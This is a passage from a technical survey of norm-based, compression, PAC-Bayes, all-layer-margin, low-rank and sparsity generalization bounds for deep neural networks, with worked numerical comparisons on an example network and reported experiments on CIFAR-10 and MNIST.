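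These bounds grow slowly with depth, and for ReLU networks with a single input the true class hardly grows at all. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* proves that, in this case, one fixed multiple of the two-layer class $\mathcal B_2$ contains $\mathcal B_L$ for every L. A standard argument for depth is that a few small layers can compute a sawtooth with exponentially many teeth. A sawtooth on the unit interval with T teeth of height 1 changes slope by 4T at about 2T points, so a two-layer network needs a path norm of order T² to compute it. By the theorem, a deeper network needs a path norm of the same order, even though it can use fewer units.

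## Bounds that measure sensitivity inside the trained network

Measurements on the training data capture cancellation between positive and negative weights, which a path norm ignores. Several bounds from 2018 and 2019 therefore replace the product of spectral norms with measured quantities. This makes uniform convergence hard to apply directly, because it requires a class of functions fixed before seeing the sample, and the measurements depend on both the sample and the trained weights.

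### Why noise fades on its way up

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and then added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer. The noise had a tenth of the input's norm. The relative error shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers.

A single matrix is enough to explain the effect. For a network input x, let $v_i(x)$ be the input to layer i and $u_i(x) = W_i v_i(x)$ the layer's output before the ReLU. The layer cushion $\mu_i$ is the largest number for which

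$$\|W_i v_i(x)\| \;\ge\; \mu_i\,\|W_i\|_F\,\|v_i(x)\|$$

holds at every training input. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so on average $W_i$ multiplies its squared length by $\|W_i\|_F^2/h$. It multiplies the squared length of the signal by at least $\mu_i^2\|W_i\|_F^2$. The typical size of the noise relative to the signal therefore changes by a factor of at most $1/(\mu_i\sqrt h)$. With h = 100 and a cushion of 0.3, it falls to a third. But a signal in a random direction gives a cushion of about $1/\sqrt h = 0.1$, and then the noise does not fade at all.

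A large cushion requires a matrix with a few dominant singular values and data that lie along the corresponding singular directions. The cushion can't exceed the ratio of the matrix's spectral norm to its Frobenius norm. In the example network with r = 100, every square layer has a cushion of exactly 0.1. With r = 10, the cushion could reach 0.32 only if each layer's inputs lay entirely in the 10 directions that the layer transmits. Randomly oriented layers again give about 0.1.

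The interlayer cushion applies the same idea to several layers acting together. Let $J_{i,j}(x)$ be the Jacobian that takes $u_i$ to $u_j$. Then $\mu_{i\to}$ is the largest number for which $\|J_{i,j}(x)\,u_i(x)\| \ge \mu_{i\to}\|J_{i,j}(x)\|_F\|u_i(x)\|$ for every training input $x$ and every $j \ge i$. When $j = i$, the Jacobian is the identity, so $\mu_{i\to}$ is at most $1/\sqrt h$.

### Compressing the trained network

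If noise fades, one can store the weights imprecisely without changing the output much. To compress $W_i$, Arora and colleagues draw k random matrices $M_1, \dots, M_k$ with entries of +1 and −1 before seeing the data. They keep only the k numbers $\langle W_i, M_l\rangle$, each the sum of the products of matching entries, and rebuild the layer as

$$\hat W_i = \frac1k\sum_{l=1}^k \langle W_i, M_l\rangle\, M_l.$$

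This equals $W_i$ on average, and its error behaves much like Gaussian noise. With high probability, replacing $W_i$ by $\hat W_i$ changes the output by at most $\varepsilon\,\|J_{i,L}\|_F\|W_i\|_F\|v_i\|$, where ε is of order $1/\sqrt k$ apart from a logarithm. The two cushions then turn this into a relative error:

$$\varepsilon\,\|J_{i,L}\|_F\,\|W_i\|_F\,\|v_i\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_i}\,\|J_{i,L}\|_F\,\|u_i\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_i\,\mu_{i\to}}\,\|f(x)\|.$$

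To keep the total error below the margin γ, each of the L layers may contribute γ/L. Solving for k gives a number of stored values of order $L^2\|f(x)\|^2/(\gamma^2\mu_i^2\mu_{i\to}^2)$ for layer i. After rounding these values, only finitely many compressed networks remain, and the bound for finite classes applies. The result is

$$\text{error rate of the compressed network} \;\le\; \text{margin error} + \tilde O\left(\frac{c\,L\,\max_x\|f(x)\|}{\gamma\sqrt m}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^L \frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}}\right).$$

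The margin error is that of the original network, and c is the largest factor by which a ReLU layer shrinks its input on the training data. The theorem also assumes that the compression noise flips few enough ReLUs for the layers above to act almost like their Jacobians.

This bound contains no product of norms. The ratio $1/(\mu_i^2\mu_{i\to}^2)$ acts as a parameter count for layer i, and it is at least h times the squared ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm. For a square layer of the example network with r = 100, this minimum is 10,000, the number of weights in the layer. The bound is then at least 13 at γ = 1, before constants and logarithms. With r = 10 and perfect alignment, it could fall to 4.2. Li and colleagues note that cushions of order $1/\sqrt h$ give a bound of order $\sqrt{L^3h^2/m}$, which is larger than a bound from counting parameters.

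The guarantee covers only the compressed network. The original network gives nearly the same outputs on the training examples but could differ on new data. The guarantee would extend to the original network if the cushion conditions carried over from the training data to all inputs, but Arora and colleagues left that question open. In *Compression Implies Generalization*, Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) used a different compression framework to extend the bounds to the original network.

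### Cushions in VGG-19

Arora and colleagues computed the effective parameter counts for VGG-19, using a version of the theorem for convolutional layers and leaving out depth, constants and logarithms.

| Layer | Weights | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 |
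| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 |

Layers 9 to 18 compress to between 1 and 3 per cent of their size, while layers 4 and 6 would need several times as many numbers as they have weights. The seven layers add up to 4.2 million effective parameters. The square root of the ratio of this total to the 50,000 training images is about 9, so the bound is vacuous even with the omitted factors set to 1. It is still far smaller than the earlier norm-based bounds, the closest of which, by Bartlett and colleagues, gives about $10^{15}$ effective parameters.

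Layer cushions also rose sharply during training, especially from layer 8 upwards, and larger cushions give a smaller bound. The other measured quantities stayed well behaved. An AlexNet trained on real labels had larger layer cushions than one trained on random labels. In VGG-19, the bound and the test error both kept falling after the training error had almost reached zero, though the bound fell by less.

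### Putting the conditions into the loss

Li and colleagues keep the original network and define the class by limiting the Jacobian. If the input-output Jacobian has norm at most Λ on the sample and every weight matrix has rank at most r, their bound is of order $B\Lambda\sqrt{Lhr/m}/\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. In a VGG-19 with unit-norm filters, the Jacobian norm was about a hundred times smaller than the product of spectral norms.

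But Λ must hold for the whole class, so one can't insert a value measured after training. Their numerical comparison with earlier bounds uses the spectral product instead. Their bound comes out at $10^4$ to $10^5$ and the others at $10^8$ or more, and the improvement comes entirely from better factors of depth and width. When the loss never exceeds 1, they can also replace $B\Lambda/\gamma$ by 1 wherever it is larger. Apart from a logarithm, the bound is then a parameter count for low-rank layers.

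A way to use measured values legitimately is to leave the class alone and change the loss. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, call this augmentation. Let z(x) be a loss between 0 and 1, and choose a limit κ for each quantity of interest, such as the norm of a hidden layer. A soft indicator $I_j(x)$ is 1 when the j-th quantity is within its limit, falls in a straight line to 0 at twice the limit, and stays at 0 beyond. The augmented loss is

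$$\tilde z(x) = 1 - \big(1 - z(x)\big)\prod_j I_j(x).$$

The augmented loss equals the original loss z(x) when the network meets every limit at x, and rises to 1 when the network badly violates any of them. It is never below z(x), so a bound on its expected value also bounds the expected original loss. If the limits are the largest values seen in training, the two losses are equal on the training data. The bound doesn't require the limits to hold on new data, because the augmented loss counts violations there as errors.

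The hard part is choosing conditions that make the augmented loss easy to cover. As in the proof of Bartlett and colleagues, the number of functions needed to cover a layer depends on the size of its inputs and on how strongly the later layers amplify an error. Wei and Ma first tried to limit each hidden layer's norm and the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer. This fails because the derivative is a product of the later layers' Jacobians, each of which changes with the hidden values, so the new factors in the loss could vary sharply.

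They solve this by limiting the Jacobian between every pair of layers. The difference between two products of Jacobians is a sum of terms in which only one factor changes, and the pairwise limits control the product of the factors on each side of it. The changing factor is the Jacobian of a single layer, so controlling its change requires an activation with a Lipschitz derivative. The ReLU doesn't have one, because its derivative jumps at zero.

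Let t be the largest norm of any hidden layer or input on the training data and σ the largest norm of any Jacobian between layers, with both at least 1. For a network that classifies every training example with margin at least γ, a simplified form of the bound is

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\big(\tfrac{\sigma}{\gamma} + L^3\sigma^2\big)\,t\,\big(1+\sum_i\|W_i\|_{2,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2} + L^2\sigma\,\big(1+\sum_i\|W_i\|_{1,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

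plus a small confidence term, where $\|W_i\|_{1,1}$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The dependence on depth is polynomial as long as σ and t stay moderate. The lower bounds that force a product of norms do not apply, because they concern classes limited by norms alone.

The polynomial factors can be large, though. For the example network with r = 100 and a smooth activation in place of the ReLU, the formula gives at least 13,000 even when σ, t and γ all equal 1, compared with 12 for the covering bound. The spectral norms of this network multiply to 1, so measuring its sensitivity instead doesn't tighten the bound. The sensitivity-based bound improves on the covering bound only when the product of spectral norms exceeds roughly $L^3\sigma^2 t$.

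Wei and Ma also penalised large Jacobians directly when training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The penalty lowered the test error from 10.44 to 8.25 per cent without data augmentation, and from 5.98 to 5.46 per cent with a low learning rate. They had deliberately weakened both settings, and neither result matched the 4.43 per cent error of the standard training recipe without the penalty.

More recent work mostly uses a lighter form of augmentation. Nong and Ledent limit only the norms of the hidden layers, so they need no Jacobians. In their bound, the measured norm of a layer's input replaces the product of the spectral norms below that layer, but the spectral norms from that layer upwards are still multiplied together. Ledent and colleagues use the same method in their bounds for low-rank networks. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) instead computes a complexity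 for each trained network from the eigenvalues of its learned features.

### ReLUs close to switching

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, reached a similar result for ReLU networks through PAC-Bayes theory. The earlier PAC-Bayes proof by Neyshabur and colleagues required that noise in the weights barely change the output on all inputs simultaneously, which brought the product of spectral norms into the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter require this only with high probability for each input separately.

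Their theorem applies when certain conditions hold at every training point. The hidden layers must have small norms and the Jacobians between layers must have small rows and small spectral norms. Every pre-activation, the number that enters a ReLU, must also be far enough from zero that the noise can't switch the unit on or off. The proof puts the conditions in order, so that when the earlier ones hold at an input, noise rarely disturbs the next. It then carries them from training data to new data one at a time, which adds a factor proportional to the depth. The bound applies to the original network and is of order

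$$\frac{L}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i\|W_i - W_i^{(0)}\|_F^2}{m}},$$

where $W_i^{(0)}$ are the initial weights and τ is the amount of noise per weight that the conditions allow. A factor of $\sqrt h$ enters through 1/τ.

The pre-activation condition is the main reason the bound is large. The bound grows with the inverse of the smallest pre-activation anywhere in the training data, and in practice a few units always have pre-activations extremely close to zero. For networks of width 40 trained on MNIST, the other measured terms were mostly between 1 and 100, but the pre-activation term was orders of magnitude larger. It was still of order 10,000 when Nagarajan and Kolter left out the 5 per cent of training points with the smallest pre-activations. It fell to about 100 when they instead left out half the units in each layer, though neither variant is a valid bound.

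The other terms grew with depth like $1.57^L$, compared with $2.15^L$ for the product of spectral norms, so the measured quantities can also grow exponentially, but more slowly. At 28 layers, $2.15^L$ is more than 6,000 times as large as $1.57^L$. The full bound was far larger than the earlier spectral bounds for shallower networks, but smaller at 28 layers.

### The all-layer margin

The augmented loss and the PAC-Bayes proof both need to control many quantities separately. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, combine them into one. Add a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the output of every layer, scaled by the norm of that layer's input:

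$$\tilde u_i = f_i(\tilde u_{i-1}) + \delta_i\,\|\tilde u_{i-1}\|, \qquad \tilde u_0 = x.$$

The all-layer margin α(x) is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$ for which the perturbations $\delta_i$ make the network misclassify x, so it is zero if the network already misclassifies x. For a linear classifier and inputs of norm 1, it equals the ordinary margin.

The definition makes the proof short. Suppose we replace each layer $f_i$ by a slightly different $\hat f_i$. We can undo the change by adding $(f_i(\tilde u_{i-1}) - \hat f_i(\tilde u_{i-1}))/\|\tilde u_{i-1}\|$ to $\delta_i$, after which the new network computes the same hidden values as the old one. The extra perturbation is no larger than the operator norm of $f_i - \hat f_i$, which for matrices is the spectral norm of their difference. Hence

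$$|\alpha(x) - \hat\alpha(x)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_i \|f_i - \hat f_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2}.$$

The other layers do not amplify the change, whatever their norms. Covering each layer to radius $\varepsilon_i$ therefore covers the all-layer margin to radius $\sqrt{\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2}$. If layer i has log covering number $C_i^2/\varepsilon_i^2$, the best division of the total radius ε gives $(\sum_i C_i)^2/\varepsilon^2$. For a network with no training errors, the error rate on new data is then at most of order

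$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sqrt m}\,\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{1}{\alpha(x_k)^2}}\;\ln^2 m,$$

plus a term that shrinks like 1/m up to logarithms. The layers' complexities add, where earlier bounds multiplied their norms. For a weight matrix, $C_i$ is at most about $\sqrt h\,\|W_i\|_F$, so a dependence on width remains.

Amplification now affects the bound only through α(x). If amplification compounds across layers on the data, a tiny perturbation near the input can change the prediction, so α(x) is small. To first order, α(x) is at least the ordinary margin divided by $\sqrt{\sum_i(\|J_i\|\,\|v_i\|)^2}$, where $J_i$ is the Jacobian from the output of linear layer i to the network's output.

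In the example network, no layer stretches its input, so perturbing the ten linear layers moves the output by at most $\prod_i(1+\|\delta_i\|) - 1$. With an ordinary margin of 1, this gives $\alpha \ge \ln 2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.22$. The table lists the resulting bound alongside the others at γ = 1, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Bound on the example network | r = 100 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
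| Bartlett and colleagues | 12 | 3.9 |
| Arora and colleagues, compressed network, best case | 13 | 4.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| Wei and Ma, augmentation, smooth activation | at least 13,000 | at least 4,300 |
| Wei and Ma, all-layer margin | 19 | 6.0 |

The all-layer margin also makes a measured bound less sensitive to a single awkward training example. Augmentation and the PAC-Bayes proof use the worst value of each quantity over the whole training set, even if the worst values occur at different examples. The all-layer margin bound instead uses the root mean square of 1/α(x) over the examples. If 1 per cent of examples have α = 0.01 and the rest have α = 1, the worst case gives a factor of 100, but the root mean square gives only about 10. Arora and colleagues handle outliers more crudely, by dropping a fraction of the examples and adding that fraction to the bound.

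A general version of the theorem gives a bound that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt m$, and at a rate close to $1/m$ when every example has a large all-layer margin. This bound is essentially the original one raised to a power between 1 and 2, so it is smaller only when the original is below 1.

The theorem covers ReLU networks without any condition on pre-activations. But α(x) is the solution of a hard minimisation problem, and Wei and Ma expect that it can't be computed exactly. A guarantee needs a lower bound on α(x), and a search for harmful perturbations finds only an upper bound. Wei and Ma give a computable lower bound based on hidden norms and Jacobians, but it again requires a smooth activation.

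An approximate search is good enough for training. For each batch of examples, Wei and Ma take one gradient step to find perturbations of the hidden layers that raise the loss, then update the weights to lower the loss under those perturbations. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the validation error of a 28-layer WideResNet from 3.82 to 3.00 per cent, and of a 16-layer one from 4.15 to 3.42 per cent. With a fifth of the labels randomised, the 16-layer network's error fell from 9.43 to 6.72 per cent. Dropout, which perturbs every hidden layer at random, did not give the same improvement. Each figure is the best validation error from a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

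The method extends to adversarial training, where ordinary peeling fails. Wei and Ma take the smallest all-layer margin over all allowed perturbations of x. This minimum changes no faster than α(x) when the layers change, so the same proof applies. Adding hidden-layer perturbations to standard adversarial training lowered the 28-layer network's error on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 45.47 to 42.38 per cent.

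## Bounds that use low rank and sparse connections

Counting a network's weights as if each could take any value ignores structure that many networks have. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and training often produces weight matrices that are close to low-rank or have many entries near zero. Several recent bounds are smaller because they use this structure.

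### Peeling through a few inputs

If a convolutional layer applies its filter (its shared set of weights) at $d$ positions, the layer's full weight matrix has a Frobenius norm $\sqrt d$ times the filter's. Theorem 1 of Golowich and colleagues multiplies these larger matrix norms together. *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (Galanti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the extra $\sqrt d$ factors by peeling one unit at a time, through the few positions that the unit reads.

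Suppose a unit reads k positions. Let $f_j$ be the function that the lower layers compute for position j, and let $W_j$ be the filter applied there, with Frobenius norm at most M. The modified peeling lemma says that, for any convex, increasing and non-negative G,

$$\mathbb{E}\sup G\Big(\Big(\sum_{j=1}^k\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i[W_jf_j(x_i)]_+\Big\|^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}\sup G\Big(\sqrt k\,M\,\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_if_j(x_i)\Big\|\Big),$$

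where the supremum on the right also runs over the position j. A sum of k squares is at most k times the largest one, which leaves a single position and a factor of $\sqrt k$. The ordinary peeling lemma then removes the filter. At the bottom of the network, the proof replaces the supremum over positions with a sum over all the ways of choosing one position per layer. This adds at most $L\ln k$ inside the logarithm.

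For a convolutional network whose layers read $k_1,\dots,k_L$ positions, the result is

$$\hat R_S\;\le\;\frac{\rho}{m}\Big(1+\sqrt{2L\ln(2\max_l k_l)}\Big)\sqrt{\prod_{l=1}^L k_l\cdot\max_j\sum_{i=1}^m\|x_{i,j}\|^2},$$

where ρ is the product of the filters' norms and $x_{i,j}$ is pixel j of image i.

The product of the $k_l$ can grow exponentially with depth, but it cancels if patches never overlap and the pixels have similar norms. The product then equals the number of pixels, and the largest squared pixel norm is about $\|x_i\|^2$ divided by that number. The resulting bound is of order $\rho B\sqrt{L/m}$, apart from the logarithm. For ten layers with $k_l = 2$ and 1,024 pixels, this is several million times smaller than the bound from applying Theorem 1 to the full matrices.

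But most convolutional networks have overlapping patches. Ten layers of 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time have $\prod k_l = 9^{10}$, while a 32 × 32 image has only 1,024 pixels. The bound is 1,845 times larger than it would be if the two numbers cancelled. Nong and Ledent criticise the bound for its explicitly exponential dependence on depth, since the required sample size grows like $k^L$.

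Galanti and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, with 247,000 and 650,000 weights, to separate two classes of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They fixed the norm of every layer except the last and used weight decay on the last layer to keep ρ small.

| Training images | ρ/√m, 5 layers | Gap, 5 layers | ρ/√m, 6 layers | Gap, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.45 | 0.182 | 12.4 | 0.210 |
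| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.013 | 2.98 | 0.014 |
| 182,394 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.61 | 0.002 |

For the five-layer network, ρ fell from 99 to about 65 as the sample grew and then stayed there, so ρ/√m shrank at least as fast as 1/√m, the desired rate. In further experiments on MNIST, ρ hardly changed with the number of channels and mostly fell as the networks got deeper.

The estimate ρ/√m, which Galanti and colleagues call relatively tight, leaves out the bound's depth factor and the product of the $k_l$. In the five-layer network, four layers take input from 9 positions each and the last from 25, so the product contributes $\sqrt{9^4\cdot 25}=405$ and the depth factor about 7. If a pixel typically has norm 1, the full bound is more than 400 even at the largest sample size. The theorem for classifiers also requires a network that fits every training label exactly, but the five-layer network had a training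 error of about 3 per cent.

The proof does not assume that a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so the bound also holds for networks with a different filter at each position. Galanti and colleagues take this as a sign that sparse connections, more than shared weights, explain the success of convolutional networks, but the bound is vacuous and therefore weak evidence for that conclusion.

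### A few large directions and a small remainder

In a fully connected layer, each unit takes input from the whole layer below, so peeling through individual units doesn't improve the bound. But the layer's weight matrix may still have low rank. Exact low rank is easy to exploit by counting parameters, as in the direct covering calculation for the example network. However, trained matrices usually have many small but nonzero singular values. Ledent and colleagues handle these with parametric interpolation, which Ledent and Alves had developed earlier for filling in missing entries of a matrix.

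Let W be an h × h matrix with singular values $a_1\ge a_2\ge\dots$, so that $\|W\|=a_1$. For p > 0, define the soft rank

$$r_p(W)=\sum_k\Big(\frac{a_k}{a_1}\Big)^p,$$

which is the p-th power of the Schatten quasi-norm divided by $\|W\|^p$. It tends to the ordinary rank as p goes to 0. Now pick a threshold t and split W into the part with singular values above t and the part with the rest.

Each singular value of W above t adds at least $(t/\|W\|)^p$ to the soft rank, so there are at most $r_p(W)(\|W\|/t)^p$ of them. Each one, together with its two singular vectors, takes about 2h numbers to describe. The log covering number of the part of W with these singular values is therefore of order $h\,r_p(W)(\|W\|/t)^p$, up to logarithmic factors. Apart from the factor $(\|W\|/t)^p$, the size of W affects it only through a logarithm.

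The remainder can have rank close to h, but its squared Frobenius norm is at most $ht^2$. A norm-based cover of radius ε then costs about $ht^2B^2/\varepsilon^2$. Raising t makes the first part cheaper and the second more expensive. When t balances the two, both are of order

$$h\;r_p(W)^{\frac{2}{p+2}}\Big(\frac{B\|W\|}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}.$$

The exponent on $B\|W\|/\varepsilon$ is 2 in a purely norm-based cover and 0 in a pure parameter count. Here, it rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 2.

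For a whole network, the proof covers one layer at a time, as Bartlett and colleagues did, so $B\|W\|$ becomes B times the product of all the spectral norms. For a 1-Lipschitz loss with values between 0 and 1 and the same p in every layer, the gap is at most of order

$$L^{\frac{p}{p+2}}\sqrt{\frac Lm}\;\left[\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(B\prod_{j=1}^L\|W_j\|\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}r_p(W_i)^{\frac{2}{p+2}}(2h)^{1+\frac{p}{p+2}}\right]^{1/2},$$

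plus terms of order $\sqrt{L^3/m}$ and $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/m}$. The extra power of h arises because the one-layer cover controls each output coordinate, while the next layer needs control of the Euclidean length, which can be $\sqrt h$ times as large.

After the square root, the product of the spectral norms has an exponent of p/(p + 2), compared with 1 in the earlier covering bound. If ten layers each have spectral norm 2, the product is 1,024, which multiplies the covering bound by 1,024 but this bound by only 10 at p = 1 and 1.4 at p = 0.1. The inverse margin 1/γ has the same reduced exponent. When the layers amplify more, the best threshold is lower, so more directions move into the part whose contribution to the bound depends on scale only through a logarithm.

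The theorem and its version with loss augmentation both hold for all values of p at once, so one can choose a different p for each layer after training.

Consider a 100 × 100 matrix with ten singular values of 1 and ninety of 0.01. Its rank is 100, but its soft rank is 24 at p = 0.4 and 11 at p = 1. The bound falls much less than the soft rank does, because a positive p also introduces extra powers of h and L. For ten such layers, the bound is lowest at p near 0.4, where it is only 14 per cent lower than at p = 0. At width 1,000, with ten singular values of 1 and the rest 0.01, the reduction is about 35 per cent.

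### The limit p = 0

When every p is 0, the product of norms appears only inside logarithms, and the required number of examples is of order $L\sum_i 2h\,\mathrm{rank}(W_i)$. If every layer has rank $r$, this is $hrL^2$ up to a constant. A separate argument removes the $\sqrt{L^3/m}$ term when every p is 0.

One factor of L comes from summing over the layers, and the other comes from the logarithm of the product of the spectral norms, which grows in proportion to depth when the norms are bounded by a constant. When the layers' spectral norms are exactly 1, Li and colleagues' bound has only one factor of L.

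For the example network, counting hr numbers for each square layer gives a bound of 4.2 at r = 100 and 1.3 at r = 10. Using 2h in place of h gives 6.0 and 1.9. Counting all 90,100 weights also gives 4.2, so low rank doesn't improve the bound at r = 100. Positive values of p don't help either, because the non-zero singular values of each layer are all equal.

The omitted constants matter here too. With the constants and logarithms that Ledent and colleagues give for a class with fixed limits, the complexity term is about 66,000 at r = 100 and 21,000 at r = 10. Much of the size of these terms comes from a loose general-purpose proof, since the direct covering calculation gave 34 and 17 with its constants included.

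For convolutional layers, the theorem counts each filter once, no matter how many positions it is applied at. A layer with $U$ output channels and patches of dimension $d$ contributes $(U+d)$ times its rank instead of $Ud$. With 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 patches, $d$ is 4,608, so a layer of rank 50 contributes 256,000 instead of about 2.4 million, the number of weights.

### Why weight decay favours low rank

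These bounds would be of little use if trained matrices had no tendency towards low rank. For deep linear networks, a 2021 theorem by Zhen Dai, Mina Karzand and Nathan Srebro, which Ledent and colleagues restate, shows where such a tendency comes from. Suppose the network's layers $V_1,\dots,V_L$ multiply to a matrix A with singular values $a_k$, and the hidden layers are wide enough not to restrict A. Then

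$$\min_{V_L\cdots V_1=A}\ \sum_{i=1}^L\|V_i\|_F^2\;=\;L\sum_k a_k^{2/L}.$$

The left-hand side is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which the network can compute A. The best factorisation handles each singular direction separately. To stretch a direction by a in total, the layers' stretching factors must multiply to a, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each factor is $a^{1/L}$. That direction then adds $La^{2/L}$ to the penalty.

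With one layer, this is the ordinary squared Frobenius norm. As L grows, $a^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every non-zero a, so the penalty divided by L approaches the rank of A. Take one matrix with singular values 2 and 0, and another with singular values 1 and 1:

| Layers | Penalty for (2, 0) | Penalty for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 20 |

A single layer with weight decay prefers to spread the stretching over both directions. Ten layers prefer to put it all into one.

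Ledent and colleagues set p = 2/L in the theorem to get a bound for deep linear classifiers. For a network with d inputs, C outputs, large L and spectral norms all equal to 1, the required sample size is about $(C+d)\sum_i\|V_i\|_F^2/L$. The weight-decay penalty $\sum_i\|V_i\|_F^2$ appears directly in the bound as an approximate rank. The PAC-Bayes bound for the same networks has an additional factor of $L^3$, which cancels any benefit from depth.

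The theory covers less for networks with ReLUs. Arthur Jacot and others have shown that, under certain conditions, weight decay in very deep networks drives the outputs of the hidden layers towards a common low rank, called the bottleneck rank. But the bounds require the weight matrices themselves to have low rank. If a layer's inputs on the training set lie in an r-dimensional subspace, some matrix of rank r would produce the same outputs on that set, but the trained matrix may have a higher rank. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that a bound that uses low-rank activations directly would need a considerably harder proof.

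### Counting non-zero weights

A matrix can also be simple because most of its entries are zero. Nong and Ledent developed a counterpart of the low-rank bound that splits each matrix by the size of its entries instead of its singular values. The bound limits the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. As before, only a limited number of entries can exceed the threshold, so a parameter-counting argument gives a small cover for them. A norm-based argument covers the remaining entries, which are all small. The final bound again raises the product of the spectral norms to the power p/(p + 2).

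As p goes to 0, the bound becomes

$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{L\,n}{m}}+\frac{L+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

where n is the total number of non-zero weights in the network. The positions of these weights may depend on the data. Listing them adds at most about $\ln(h^2)$ per weight to the log covering number, so the extra cost is only logarithmic. The bound of Galanti and colleagues, in contrast, requires a pattern of connections fixed before training.

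Nong and Ledent compare how much a layer contributes to different bounds, ignoring depth, when the layer has spectral norm 1 and its n non-zero weights all have size 1. The contribution is $\sqrt{n/m}$ in their own bound, $\sqrt{h^2/m}$ in a full parameter count, and $\sqrt{nh/m}$ in the spectral bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and in the PAC-Bayes bound.

Sparse and low-rank matrices are different classes. A diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal has only h non-zero weights but full rank, while a rank-1 matrix may have no zero entries. The example network shows the difference. In the table, the two counting bounds omit constants and logarithms, and the peeling bound assumes inputs spread evenly over the 100 coordinates. The diagonal networks have a last row with one non-zero entry.

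| Square layers | Galanti and colleagues | Ledent and colleagues, p = 0 | Nong and Ledent, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, r = 100 | 0.0021 | 4.2 | 0.42 |
| Hadamard, r = 100 | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Ten ones on the diagonal, r = 10 | 0.0021 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Dense with equal rows, r = 10 | 1,600 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The peeling bound works very well when each unit has one input but is useless when each has 100. The counting bounds vary far less, because their count can't exceed the total number of weights. None of the three bounds is smallest in every row. Nong and Ledent suggest that future work combine the two kinds of structure, for matrices that are the sum of a sparse part and a low-rank part. They also cite Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), who give a version of parametric interpolation for transformers.

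### Experiments on width

Both interpolation papers focus mainly on how the bounds change as networks get wider, and both leave out constants and logarithms when evaluating them. Ledent and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with three non-linear hidden layers of width 300 to 700. To encourage low rank, they put four linear layers before each non-linear one and used the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90 per cent or more. Accuracy and the generalisation gap did not change with width. Their bound grew more slowly with width than every earlier bound they tested, including the chain-rule bound, whose unknown constant they optimistically set to 1 or 2.

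The CIFAR-10 experiments used networks with three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones, with widths from 100 to 1,000 and all spectral norms held at 1. The bound based on parameter count grew linearly with width throughout. With moderate values of p, the new bounds also grew linearly up to width 300, then stayed roughly level until 700, as the test error did. From 800 they rose again and became less stable. For the widest network, the best p was 0 in the convolutional layers and larger in the fully connected ones, where the singular values fell more steeply.

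Nong and Ledent trained similar networks with fully connected layers 400 to 1,000 units wide, adding a penalty with p = 0.5 that pushes weights towards zero. At every width, both their bound and the low-rank bound were much smaller than a parameter count. When they used loss augmentation to reduce the norm-based factors, the best values of p increased.

These bounds grow more slowly with width, but both papers acknowledge that they remain vacuous for large networks. In the CIFAR-10 networks at width 1,000, the three square fully connected matrices alone contain three million weights. With eight layers and 50,000 training images, a rough calculation from this count gives a bound of at least 22. The low-rank bound at p = 0 would fall below 1 only if all three matrices had rank 1. The sparse bound would fall below 1 only if the whole network had fewer than 6,250 non-zero weights, about 0.2 per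 cent of the number in those three matrices.

### What a refined parameter count leaves out

The interpolation proofs still cover each layer separately, so their bounds don't depend on whether successive layers reinforce or cancel each other. For the example network with r = 10, the low-rank bound is 1.3 whether or not the subspaces of successive layers line up.

Near p = 0, the bounds also barely depend on the size of the weights or the margins, a weakness they share with the VC dimension. Two networks with the same ranks get nearly the same complexity term, even if one learned real labels and the other memorised random ones. A larger p restores some dependence on the size of the weights, but it also raises the exponent on the product of the spectral norms.

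## A separate complexity for each trained network

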